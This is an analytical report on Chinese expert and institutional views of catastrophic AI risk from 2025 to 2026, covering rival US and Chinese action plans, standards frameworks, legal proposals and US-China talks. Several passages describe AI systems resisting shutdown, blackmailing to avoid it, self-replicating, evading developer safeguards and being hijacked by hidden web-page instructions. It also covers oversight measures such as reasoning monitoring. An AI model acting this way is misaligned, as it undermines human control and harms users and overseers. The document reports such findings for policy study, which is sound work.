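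In the last part of the essay, Xiao attributes the policy to the "tech right," a movement of conservative Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and investors who favor free markets and dislike both regulation and "woke" culture. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, played a central role in drafting the plan, and Xiao also mentions Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. Xiao concludes that the policy reflects the tech right's principles. The essay makes no recommendations to Washington or Beijing.

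Xiao comes closest to discussing catastrophic risk in the remark about precautionary oversight. The essay does not mention the plan's sections on testing frontier models, biosecurity, or interpretability and control. These omissions do not necessarily mean that Xiao, who had written of "the existential risks of AI" in April, had lost interest in the subject by September.

But the essay also leaves out the export controls on chipmaking equipment, the campaign against Chinese influence at the UN and the testing of Chinese models for Party talking points. Any Chinese specialist in international security would consider these important. Xiao was evidently writing about American domestic policy, which fills the first two of the plan's three parts, and passed over the third, on diplomacy and security. That part also covers biosecurity and the testing of frontier models.

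That explanation is incomplete, because the sections on interpretability and evaluation are in the first part, just before the pages on government and military adoption, and Xiao summarized the military measures in some detail. Xiao may have thought the research proposals minor. They also fit badly with the essay's portrait of a government that puts progress before precaution. A reader who knew the plan only from this essay would think that Washington had dropped the subject of dangerous AI.

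Xiao's center was still working on the subject in late July, when CISS co-hosted a workshop called "Early Warning and Crisis Coordination for Advanced AI" with Xue Lan's institute, Concordia AI, and American and British partners. It took place on the sidelines of Shanghai's World AI Conference (WAIC). The participants met under a confidentiality rule, so the workshop is evidence of the center's interests but not of Xiao's own. The September essay shows only that an American declaration of a race did not, by itself, prompt Xiao to repeat a warning about catastrophe made five months earlier. Xiao returned to the subject of guardrails in 2026.

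### China's own action plan

Three days after the American plan, WAIC published the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Most of its 13 points are about development: faster adoption in industry, more data centers and clean power, open-source communities, shared data, and help for poorer countries. The plan puts the UN at the center of AI governance and does not mention the United States.

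The plan's tenth point covers safety. It calls on countries to assess risks promptly, sort AI systems into risk categories, build a system for testing them, and share information about threats and emergencies. It also calls on them to make AI easier to interpret and to trace how people use it, to prevent misuse. Elsewhere the plan proposes safety guidelines for open-source communities. It also proposes platforms through which countries would recognize one another's safety tests. The introduction uses Xi's phrase from the April Politburo session, "unprecedented risks and challenges," but the plan does not mention weapons, deception, red lines or AI escaping human control. It also does not assign anyone to carry out the measures. Because the conference issued the plan, not the central government, it is better evidence of what China wanted other countries to hear than of what Chinese regulators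 meant to do.

Premier Li Qiang opened the conference the same day. According to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025), Li said that countries urgently needed to agree on how to weigh AI's development against its security risks. He also said that humans should always control AI and proposed a global AI cooperation organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. Concordia AI, whose staff attended, found the message very similar to that of his 2024 speech. At a meeting of ministers, the science minister, Yin Hejun, described technological monopolies and the gap between rich and poor countries as major challenges. These are complaints about who controls AI and have little to do with the risk of humans losing control of it.

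Some Chinese scholars took up this theme in the official press, including Liang Zheng, a policy scholar at Xue Lan's institute, who wrote a column for the state news agency in mid-August. In *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, Liang (2025) wrote that the Chinese plan reflected "broad international consensus" and would give new momentum to AI's development and governance. From the headline on, Liang stresses the hazard of exclusion, in which some countries share in the technology and others are left behind.

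In *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025), published in China Daily on 11 August, Liu Dian of Fudan University praised the same document as a "forward-looking framework" that joins a philosophy of governance to institutions and practical steps. Liu sees the lack of a workable global order for AI as the problem to solve. The newspaper illustrated the article with DeepSeek's logo, an unusually direct link between the company's success and the government's diplomatic offer.

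The two columns show how a scholar close to the government could respond to the American plan, by presenting the Chinese one as more generous. They are not strong evidence of what their authors fear, because state media publish such articles to explain and praise a new policy, and this policy did not discuss extinction.

### The safety events in Shanghai

The week's warnings about catastrophe came from other meetings. The fourth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July. According to IDAIS, the participants focused on AI systems that deceive people and might escape human control. In their statement, known as the Shanghai Consensus, they emphasized that some AI systems can already get around their developers' safeguards and tend to do so. Earlier IDAIS statements had described this danger mostly as a future one.

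The signatories wanted developers of advanced models to be required to test them rigorously, including by attacking them, and to monitor them before and after release. They also wanted countries to agree on verifiable red lines that AI must never cross, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks, and researchers to put more work into systems that are safe by design. The red lines go back to the Beijing meeting of March 2024, and the Shanghai text adds the emphasis on verifying them. The title of the Chinese version begins "Ensuring the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems" (确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制). It names the danger without relying on the ambiguous *anquan*, so Chinese readers could hardly mistake it for a statement about censorship or data leaks.

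Xue Lan and Fu Ying signed, as they had in Beijing and Venice. The list of signatories IDAIS published also has new names, including Gao Qiqi, a professor of international relations at Fudan, and Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who work at CAICT, which writes standards and tests models. Zeng Yi signed all three previous statements but is not on this list. He had often spoken of extinction, so it seems more likely that he missed the meeting than that he changed his mind.

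The statement is good evidence that Xue and Fu still supported what they had endorsed in 2024, and Gao, a governance scholar, joined them in signing it. It is weaker evidence of how the three would express their views on their own, because computer scientists set the agenda.

WAIC opened on 26 July. Concordia AI reports that Huo Fupeng, who runs a center at the National Development and Reform Commission, spoke at CnAISDA's three-hour plenary on development and safety. Huo said that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government," which no official had publicly confirmed before. Singer and colleagues had guessed in June that the commission was CnAISDA's backer, and Huo's appearance makes that more likely.

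Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned at the session that people could misuse advanced AI in areas such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAICT seems to have added this concern without dropping its earlier one about loss of control. In 2023 it had written about large models getting out of control, and two of Yu's colleagues had just signed a statement about that risk.

At the same session CAICT released a new version of the safety commitments that 17 companies had made in December 2024. Five more had joined, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo. The companies now promised to prevent risks "in frontier fields," to assess more carefully how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations, and to take part in international safety discussions. A company could sign the new text without changing much, because it does not explain what the frontier risks are and drops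 the old version's references to AI agents and robots.

The most surprising speech came from Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April but had not previously spoken in public about the dangers of frontier models. He spent one slide on safety in a keynote about systems that plan and act for themselves. He argued that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control." Gao Wen's 2021 paper had described this mechanism, recursive self-improvement, as a road to catastrophe.

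Zheng added that rapid deployment might give a company or a country a temporary strategic advantage, but would probably make AI harder to explain and to supervise. He is not reported to have singled out the US or China. His remark sounds like a reply to the White House, which had declared a race three days earlier, but it applies equally to China's own AI+ campaign. It isn't known whether he told the Politburo the same thing. Zheng is a scientist and can't be counted among the governance scholars. Nor can Yao, who, according to Jin, told a reporter at the conference that human-level AI was arriving faster than expected.

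The Shanghai AI Laboratory did the most to turn such warnings into procedures. It published a framework with Concordia AI for managing severe risks. The framework sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as biological weapons, self-replication and AI research that runs without human control. A companion report describes tests of 18 leading models against these red lines and indicators.

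Geoffrey Hinton made the argument to officials in person on what was apparently his first trip to China. He met a vice minister of science and Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, a Politburo member. The official summaries mention safety only in general terms.

### Did Washington leave the ground free?

Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford, saw the Chinese plan as a charm offensive. *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* (Mok, 2025) argues that China wants "to take over the void left by the Americans" in global governance and to move the writing of AI standards into UN bodies where governments make the final decisions. On this view, the Shanghai document was meant for a foreign audience. Mok thought it had appeared only in Chinese, but the foreign ministry's website carries an English text from the same night, which supports his argument.

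Mok was writing about the Chinese government. Applied to scholars, the argument would be that safety became an attractive cause once Washington had given it up, because a Chinese expert could now promote it and make the United States look bad by comparison. The argument draws its appeal from the near-simultaneous release of the two plans, which existing schedules mostly explain. WAIC had also met in July in 2023 and 2024, and the 180 days in Trump's January order ran out on 22 July. Mok allows that the timing may have been a coincidence, while in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*, Graham Brookie says flatly that it was not. The Chinese organizers could have worked out the American deadline and may well have looked forward to the contrast, but they didn't need the American plan to write theirs. Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist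 writing in the same collection, describes the Chinese plan as the product of a strategy that was already years old.

The scholars' own record is harder to reconcile with the theory that Chinese experts rushed to fill a gap left by Washington. Xue coauthored the *Science* paper on extreme risks in May 2024, when Biden was president and the US AI Safety Institute was at work. His school at Tsinghua University posted a Chinese translation within a week, so the message was not only for foreigners. The Shanghai dialogue began the day before the American plan came out. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at WAIC in 2025 and 15 in 2024, whereas such a rush should have produced a much larger increase.

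Xiao's essay is also evidence against the theory. It describes an American government that has abandoned precaution, which would naturally support an argument that China should take the lead on safety, but Xiao never makes that argument. Liang and Liu did promote Chinese leadership, but in the name of inclusion and global order.

The theory is better at explaining official support. In July 2025 the subject moved up from side events to a plenary, an official of the economic planning agency endorsed CnAISDA, and 22 companies promised to discuss safety abroad. American withdrawal made all of this more useful to Beijing. The withdrawal probably affected the scholars' prominence more than what they said.

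### The case for convergence

Just Security's *The AI Action Plans*, by contrast, describes the two governments as becoming more alike. Both wanted to spread AI through their economies as fast as possible, export it with the help of open models, and manage its risks without holding it back. The US moved toward this position when Trump demoted safety, which had ranked about equal with economic opportunity under Biden, and China did so by slowly adding coverage of frontier risks to policy documents that had said little about them. The essay suggests that each government believes it can deal with the risks after securing its competitive position, and that neither wants strict rules that the other might ignore. The Diplomat's *In Some Ways, Trump's New AI Action Plan Actually Looks Familiar* (2025) also noted similarities to China's approach in the American plan.

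The texts of the two plans bear out part of this:

| | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | "Try-first" culture in industry and government | "AI Plus" across industry and public services |
| Dangers discussed | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, engineered pathogens, hidden flaws in foreign models | Misuse in general, data security, bias |
| Who tests models | CAISI, with other agencies and the developers | Nobody named |
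| Open models | Government support, release left to the developer | Government support, with safety guidelines for open-source communities |
| Other countries | Allies to adopt American export controls | UN-led governance, mutual recognition of safety tests |

Just Security concludes that the American plan is more sophisticated on frontier risks than the Chinese one. That is right about these two documents, but they are different kinds of document. The 28-page American plan instructs named agencies, while the Chinese plan is a short diplomatic text that had to be acceptable to dozens of governments. China's domestic safety framework of September 2024 had already described AI replicating itself and seizing control, a possibility missing from the American plan. In September 2025, ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* made a fairer comparison, between the American plan and a newer Chinese one that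 ministries have to implement.

*Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership*, another Just Security essay, argues that the two plans show a widening rift. The American plan attacks regulation and treats China as an adversary, while the Chinese plan calls for common standards and does not generally favor deregulation. The disagreement is partly about what to compare. The plans differ greatly in tone and in their approach to relations with other countries. But neither proposes slowing frontier AI for fear of catastrophe, and the case for convergence is stronger on that question, which is the one that matters here.

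The evidence that Chinese scholars followed their government toward lighter risk management is mixed. Xiao did not see the American policy as similar to China's, and attributed it to an ideology peculiar to Silicon Valley. Liang and Liu, writing for state media, stressed development and cooperation. But Xue, Fu and Gao still supported binding rules for developers. They endorsed compulsory safety tests and internationally verified red lines in the same week that the Chinese and US governments published plans containing neither.

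## Risk in reports, legal proposals and standards, September 2025 to April 2026

On 15 September 2025, TC260, the committee behind China's main AI safety standards, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework with China's computer emergency response center. Both bodies work under the CAC, which guided the project. The framework describes the danger of AI escaping human control in stronger terms than the committee used in 2024. The Chinese action plan of July 2025 had left that danger out. Scholars and companies also took part in the project. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, mentions research organizations and leading enterprises, and Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgments. The framework therefore shows what regulators, advisers and companies were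 jointly willing to publish, but it is only indirect evidence of what any one scholar thinks.

### A sudden leap in intelligence

In 2024 TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that gathers resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The new version, according to The Straits Times, adds that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. If progress is gradual, regulators can tighten their rules as the danger grows, but a leap might leave them no time to do so.

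TC260 also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control." An expert interpretation that the CAC later posted on its website explained the principle as a guard against loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development, and mentioned a possible scenario of "AI breaking loose." The principle's wording alone did not make clear that it covered such severe risks. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) notes that Chinese writing on AI had no established definition of loss of control (失控). In ordinary use, the word covers machines that stop following their rules or their operators' wishes, such as a faulty traffic light, as well as people who can no longer manage a machine.

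Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also wrote an explainer, which may be the same text. Hong considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the framework's most important updates and wrote that it had brought AI's existential risks "into policy considerations." Hong's examples were people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI evolving behavior that nobody can control.

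The framework also uses the phrase "loss of control" in its passage on weapons, where it means loss of control over knowledge. TC260 fears that terrorists and extremist groups could learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from AI systems that look up outside documents while composing an answer. This is a risk of misuse, and TC260's remedy only partly addresses it. As in 2024, TC260 asks developers to keep sensitive material out of training data, but a model that searches outside documents can still find such material there.

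For runaway AI, the framework recommends human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision, and "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures go only slightly beyond the emergency controls of 2024. In the runaway scenario, the system has copied itself elsewhere, so its operators' off switch would not stop it.

The success of DeepSeek and other Chinese developers most clearly influenced what TC260 wrote about open-weight models. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of such models' risks, and attribute it to the speed at which Chinese developers had released models. TC260 warns that defects in an open model can spread to the products that other developers build on it, and that criminals will find it easier to train "malicious models." The only countermeasure it proposes is to assess the spread of such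 defects more closely. Even so, TC260, a body under the CAC, was acknowledging the risks of open release, which Fu Ying had defended in February and the July action plan had promoted.

The framework is not binding. It covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer expect control of politically sensitive content to remain the main reason for binding rules. But they think TC260 wrote the framework mostly for Chinese readers. The committee released it during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China promoted the spread of AI. The first framework had also led to domestic standards within months. This weakens the suspicion that official talk of catastrophe is meant only for foreigners.

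SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that the framework keeps the structure of the previous version and adds finer risk classes and a way of grading them. The grade depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organizations to help turn the grading scheme into a formal standard.

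On 22 September the same committee, TC260, published practice guidelines for AI emergencies. They cover harmful content, data leaks and tampering, and attacks on AI systems, and they sort incidents into four levels of severity, the most severe of which includes AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, found brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks and none to loss of control, although TC260 had warned of machines seizing power no more than a week earlier. The guidelines do set up response teams, drills and a duty to report serious incidents to regulators, all of which could be useful in a worse crisis than the ones they describe.

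### How CAICT ranked the danger

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a 58-page report on 24 November 2025 on which AI risks deserve attention first. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, translates the report's title as "AI Safety/Security Research Report," using both English words for *anquan*.

CAICT starts by judging how severe the harm from a risk would be. It then judges how likely the harm is, and how mature the technology behind it is. Together, the three judgments determine how urgently government and industry should act. Concordia AI summarizes the results in AI Safety in China:

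| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risks already present in current systems (no example given) | High | High | Already in use | High |
| Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium-low |
| Risks of applications still at the proof-of-concept stage | Not given | Not given | Low | Low |

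CAICT thus ranks a chatbot that leaks customer data above a machine that escapes human control. Suppose an escape would do a million times as much harm as a leak but is a thousand times less likely. Multiplying harm by likelihood would make the escape a thousand times more important. So CAICT must either think an escape is far less likely than that, or not allow extreme severity to make up for low odds. The maturity criterion pushes loss of control further down the ranking. A disaster that requires technology nobody has built is also unlikely to happen soon, so the method partly counts the same fact twice.

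As written, CAICT's ranking is a judgment about timing and does not show that its concern has weakened. CAICT warned in 2023 that loss of control over large models could end in catastrophe, and it still rates the severity as very high. The 2023 warning was about how bad the outcome could be, and nothing in it shows that CAICT thought the danger was near. CAICT now calls the danger remote, but it also asks for long-term monitoring and technical preparation as AI becomes more capable.

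Ranking a risk as a low priority can mean that nobody works on it. CAICT's first safety benchmark, from April 2024, tested models for an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity," according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The results CAICT published during 2025 covered only hallucination (made-up facts) and the security of models that write code. CAICT had therefore narrowed its testing months before it could cite the ranking as a reason.

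CAICT's tests show that it considered the risks of coding models urgent. It examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of the more advanced attempts to get around their safeguards. In early 2025, mostly company researchers had discussed the dangers of China's own open models, but by November CAICT, a state think tank, was measuring them as a cybersecurity problem. The report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had raised in Shanghai four months earlier.

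The ranking depends most on the estimate of likelihood, and the evidence for that estimate was thin. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory had recently tested 21 language models in two invented situations, a surge in workload and a cut to a model's computing resources. More than half of the models showed a tendency toward "uncontrolled self-replication." The result shows that one step in TC260's scenario could already be tested, but not that a model could escape from a real company, because the researchers designed the situations to bring out this behavior.

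CAICT itself collected more evidence of this kind in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Research Report"), published in January. The report states that governance around the world has moved from "macro" risks to concrete risks in industry. Yet it cites experiments in which OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of trials to avoid a shutdown. It also mentions the October 2025 statement by scientists on the risks of superintelligence. For models that only appear to obey the rules, it recommends tests that hide from a model whether it is in training or in use, "lie detectors," and monitoring of a model's written reasoning.

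The January report also acknowledges that the probability of some harms, including the use of AI for biological and chemical weapons, is hard to calculate. That is a problem for a ranking that uses likelihood to decide which risks can wait. The problem is worse in TC260's scenario of a leap, because a risk that moves up the ranking only as the technology matures could reach the top too late to prepare for it.

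On 10 February 2026 CAICT widened its tests again by releasing version 2.0 of the benchmark, which adds deception, loss of control, self-awareness in models and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI, in AI Safety in China, cautions that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 cover only some of these. The new benchmark is good evidence that loss of control was still on CAICT's agenda after the November ranking, and the evidence will be stronger once CAICT publishes results.

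### Zeng Yi's case for slowing down

Zeng Yi also treats superintelligence as a long-run problem, but he thinks it calls for restraint now. In November 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, China's most prominent forum on internet governance, which the CAC organizes. About 40 experts contributed. *为人类共同福祉构建全球人工智能安全与治理体系* (2025) ("Building a Global AI Safety and Governance System for the Common Well-Being of Humanity") opens with familiar harms, such as the 11,079 security incidents that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded in the year to June 2024. It then covers risks to strategic stability, international security "and even human survival" from the misuse of AI for weapons and from loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence.

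The authors want the UN at the center of the response. Countries would agree on which uncontrollable risks threaten humanity's survival and jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive weapons work. They would share testing tools so that one country could warn others early. If a catastrophic risk appeared, emergency rules would allow for suspending dangerous experiments and halting model deployment. The July action plan had also proposed sharing information about threats, but it included nothing like a power to halt deployment.

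Such a system would need American participation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the UN Security Council in September that the United States would "totally reject" centralized international control of AI. The authors still kept the UN at the center, as Chinese diplomats did, though they acknowledged that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border safety tests of frontier models.

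Concordia AI thinks the report could influence the CAC because the regulator has close ties to the conference. Concordia also found that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety. Politicians on the main stage did not take up the question of human survival, which the experts had raised in a conference document.

Zeng reached a larger audience on 9 January 2026, when the Party's main newspaper published his exchange with Peng Fei, one of its commentators, as *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence"). Five weeks later, China Daily published English excerpts from an interview between the two men as *Superintelligence development* (2026), whose headline ends "Better slow than sorry." The discussion was prompted by an open letter from autumn 2025 that called for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence.

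Zeng distinguishes artificial general intelligence, a tool that approaches or matches human abilities, from superintelligence, which would surpass people in every respect and might become conscious. People could not understand much of what a superintelligence thought or did, and would have less control over it. He hopes that it would be "superaltruistic" but asks what would happen if it were "super-malevolent." He argues that it could cause a catastrophe even without malice, because its abilities could magnify a slight difference between its goals and human values.

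He thinks developers can handle leaks and disinformation by repeatedly attacking, repairing and re-testing their models. He doubts that the current method of teaching values to AI, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it on the ratings, would work on a superintelligence. He proposes instead that AI develop its own empathy and altruism. This responds to a problem he raised at the Security Council in 2023, when he said that nobody had given superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind. He calls the proposal an "ideal vision" and does not explain how to achieve it.

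Zeng was more definite on policy. He argued that developers should not lower safeguards to make a model more capable, and that slowing down is better than risking an irreversible disaster. He thought one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone would take global cooperation and an effective international institution. He also argued that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. After DeepSeek, China is plainly one of those countries, although Zeng did not mention the company and had only praise for Chinese initiatives.

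Zeng was as worried as he had been in 2023, despite DeepSeek's success and the American plan. It is more surprising that the Party's own newspaper, People's Daily, printed his case for going slower when the campaign to spread AI through the economy was a year old. Printing an interview does not mean the newspaper agrees with it, and China Daily added a disclaimer.

Zeng had praised the UN's new scientific panel on AI as a step toward the institution he wanted. On 12 February the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members. The two from China are Song Haitao, who runs an AI institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Wang had signed a 2024 declaration on AI safety risks, but Concordia AI describes both men as mainly interested in applying AI and building institutions. The US government called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's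 mandate.

### Zhou Hui's safety valve

Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants a power to stop dangerous AI work inside China. In a journal essay in late 2025, he called for a comprehensive AI law as soon as possible. He described the existing rules as a patchwork of broad principles, sector-specific rules and low-level regulations, with weak enforcement and unclear authority. He opposed developing AI first and regulating it later, because the risks affect whole systems and would be hard to contain afterward. He also argued that a law would give China more influence over global rules, a reason that appeals to officials who do not fear superintelligence.

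Only a small part of the essay is about catastrophe. Zhou cites warnings by leading AI scientists that a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours could threaten human survival. Once the main law has passed, he wants to add a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. To prevent abuse, the State Council could use this power only under strict conditions.

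The group's 2024 model law included licenses for high-risk uses, but a license applies to one developer's product. The safety valve would let the cabinet stop everyone's work on a technology, including work still in the laboratory. No other Chinese legal scholar in these months proposed so strong a remedy. Zhou admits that China's lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. The safety valve would come after such a law, which the legislature was not treating as urgent. The AI article it had added to the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October provides for better risk monitoring but puts no new duties on developers.

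Zhou sounded milder in an article that he and Zhang Linghan, who leads the rival drafting group, published in *Science* that autumn with coauthors including Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek. They praised Chinese rules for exempting research and the open release of models. They also recognized possible "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models, recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, and urged Chinese developers to give better evidence that such systems are safe. Wu thus joined a call for more caution at the frontier, though it would place little burden on DeepSeek.

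The best evidence that Zhou's group had become more concerned comes from its model law. Catastrophe was not a main subject of version 3.0, from March 2025. In early 2026 the group published ten planned changes for version 4.0, including one on the "extreme safety risks" of large foundation models. Developers would have to monitor and assess their models and take technical measures against catastrophic crises, whether caused by a loss of control or by one failure that sets off others. Another change extends the same duties to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The group had not yet released the full text, so the wording could still change.

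At about the same time, Zhang Linghan's university published its own list of research topics in AI law, which state media shared widely. The list describes risks as shifting from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme," and names misuse and loss of control. It calls for frontier safety standards, early warning, emergency procedures and rules on who is accountable for extreme risks. Zhang had proposed lighter duties for some open-source developers the previous May. The list and the rival model law are not independent signs of a trend, because many of the outside experts the university invited also wrote the model law.

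Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University reached a conclusion closer to CAICT's. They don't think open-source models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this. They want a permanent national center to assess open models and sort them by what they can do and how widely they might spread. The most dangerous group would be highly capable models that could pose a serious threat in the hands of malicious people. The center would at least give regulators a way to tell when regulation had become urgent.

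China's open models gave these lawyers more to regulate, but Zhou relied on the warnings of AI scientists when he wrote about human survival. There is little sign that the American plan influenced any of these proposals.

### Biological weapons and misjudgment between great powers

In a journal article in late 2025, Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar and dean of Jilin University's School of International and Public Affairs, warned that AI could make it easier for terrorists to obtain or reconstruct dangerous biological material. She was especially worried about people removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is much easier when the weights are public.

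Xiao Xi thinks governance has fallen behind the technology. International documents on AI are mostly non-binding principles, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no legally binding way to check whether its members comply. Rivalry between the great powers reduces trust, and poorer countries struggle to access the databases they need for their own safety. She proposes stronger cooperation, mainly through the UN. She also expects AI to help by detecting outbreaks earlier and improving decisions in emergencies.

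She fears misuse, and her remedy depends on the cooperation she describes as failing. Concordia AI sees a chance for cooperation because President Trump and a senior State Department official had spoken in favor of using AI to verify the convention. If so, biology was one area in which cooperation was still possible after the turn in US policy.

A Chinese government white paper on arms control, published on 27 November, called the risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses "increasingly prominent." Concordia AI believes this was the first document issued directly by the central government to single out this risk. The white paper's sections on nuclear and biological weapons don't mention AI. China had recently hosted a workshop on AI and chemicals with the international chemical weapons watchdog, so the government may have included the risk to advertise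 that work. In a December lecture, the computer scientist Zhang Ya-Qin said that the threat of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse had risen from "low" to "medium." He put fully autonomous general intelligence 15 to 20 years away.

Li Yan directs the institute for technology and cybersecurity at CICIR, the state security ministry's think tank. In an interview in autumn 2025, she warned that people could lose control of advanced systems that learn by themselves, and noted that the UN secretary-general had compared this risk to pandemics. She also warned that uncertainty about new technology could lead great powers to misjudge each other, and that without ways to manage a crisis, the confrontation could escalate out of control.

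Li blamed Washington for much of this. In her account, the United States sees China's rise as a "tech war," deregulates at home, and shares technology with a small group of allies while shutting others out. She described China's own response as self-reliance, openness and supervision of risks. The turn in US policy shaped her argument about risk, since she treated American behavior as part of the danger, but she also listed runaway AI. The CICIR essay of December 2024 had discussed weapons but not loss of control, so the range of risks discussed at the institution had widened, although Li did not write the earlier essay.

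An unofficial workshop on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 also dealt with crisis management between governments. The hosts included Fu Ying's center and Xue Lan's institute, both at Tsinghua, as well as Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups. Most of them had also been involved in the Shanghai workshop on early warning the previous July. The two Tsinghua institutions were therefore still working on AI crises seven months after the American plan, but the workshop is not evidence of what Fu or Xue personally thought.

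### The standards committee's priorities in 2026

On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up a working group solely for AI safety. Until then, a group that also handled subjects such as quantum computing had done most of this work. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the new group. One of its vice-chairs is Wei Kai of CAICT, who signed the Shanghai statement on deceptive AI in July 2025. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognize one another's safety tests.

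The public was worried about more immediate risks from OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts on a user's behalf and had spread rapidly in China that winter. The national emergency response center warned in March that hidden instructions on a web page could cause it to leak data, and that it might misinterpret what its user wanted. The Ministry of State Security published a guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual," which got more than a million views on one social network. These warnings about leaks, bad plugins and misinformation resembled the alarms about hacking during the DeepSeek craze a year earlier, except that OpenClaw could take actions by itself.

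On 4 April, TC260 published its priorities for the year: the grading of AI applications, ratings of how well organizations manage AI safety, humanlike chatbots, agents, guardrails and data protection. Grading follows directly from the September framework, and work on agents could help keep more capable systems under control. The list has no separate item for weapons, deception or self-replication.

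## The Beijing summit and proposals for US-China guardrails, May and June 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, an AI model that can find weaknesses in software and work out how to exploit them. Fearing misuse, Anthropic gave access only to a small group of trusted users. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author takes part in unofficial US-China talks, reports that the model alarmed the US government and that Singapore's cybersecurity agency asked the boards of companies that run critical infrastructure to rethink their defenses. Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and he and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI, the first since the Geneva meeting of May 2024.

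The presidents left most of the details open. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, confirmed the talks on 19 May without saying what they would cover. The White House had not yet formally announced them, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the purpose was to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models," Semafor reported. Before the summit, the Wall Street Journal had described a longer agenda. According to a summary in *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), by Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), that agenda included frontier models that fail or escape control, autonomous weapons that misbehave, and attacks by terrorists or criminals using open-source models.

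Anthropic's disclosure of Mythos may explain why Washington agreed to talk, but some Chinese scholars had asked for cooperation before then. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for new official talks, and at the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Both appeals are in Concordia AI's newsletter issue on the summit, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

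### Four proposals for the talks

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS published two essays just before Trump arrived. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that calling AI development a race, as the American AI Action Plan does, makes AI more dangerous. She says governments that want to win put speed before safety, become reluctant to share information about risks, and start to see each other's precautions as hostile moves. She also finds the idea of a race misleading because the two countries still depend on the same supply chains, researchers and open-source software.

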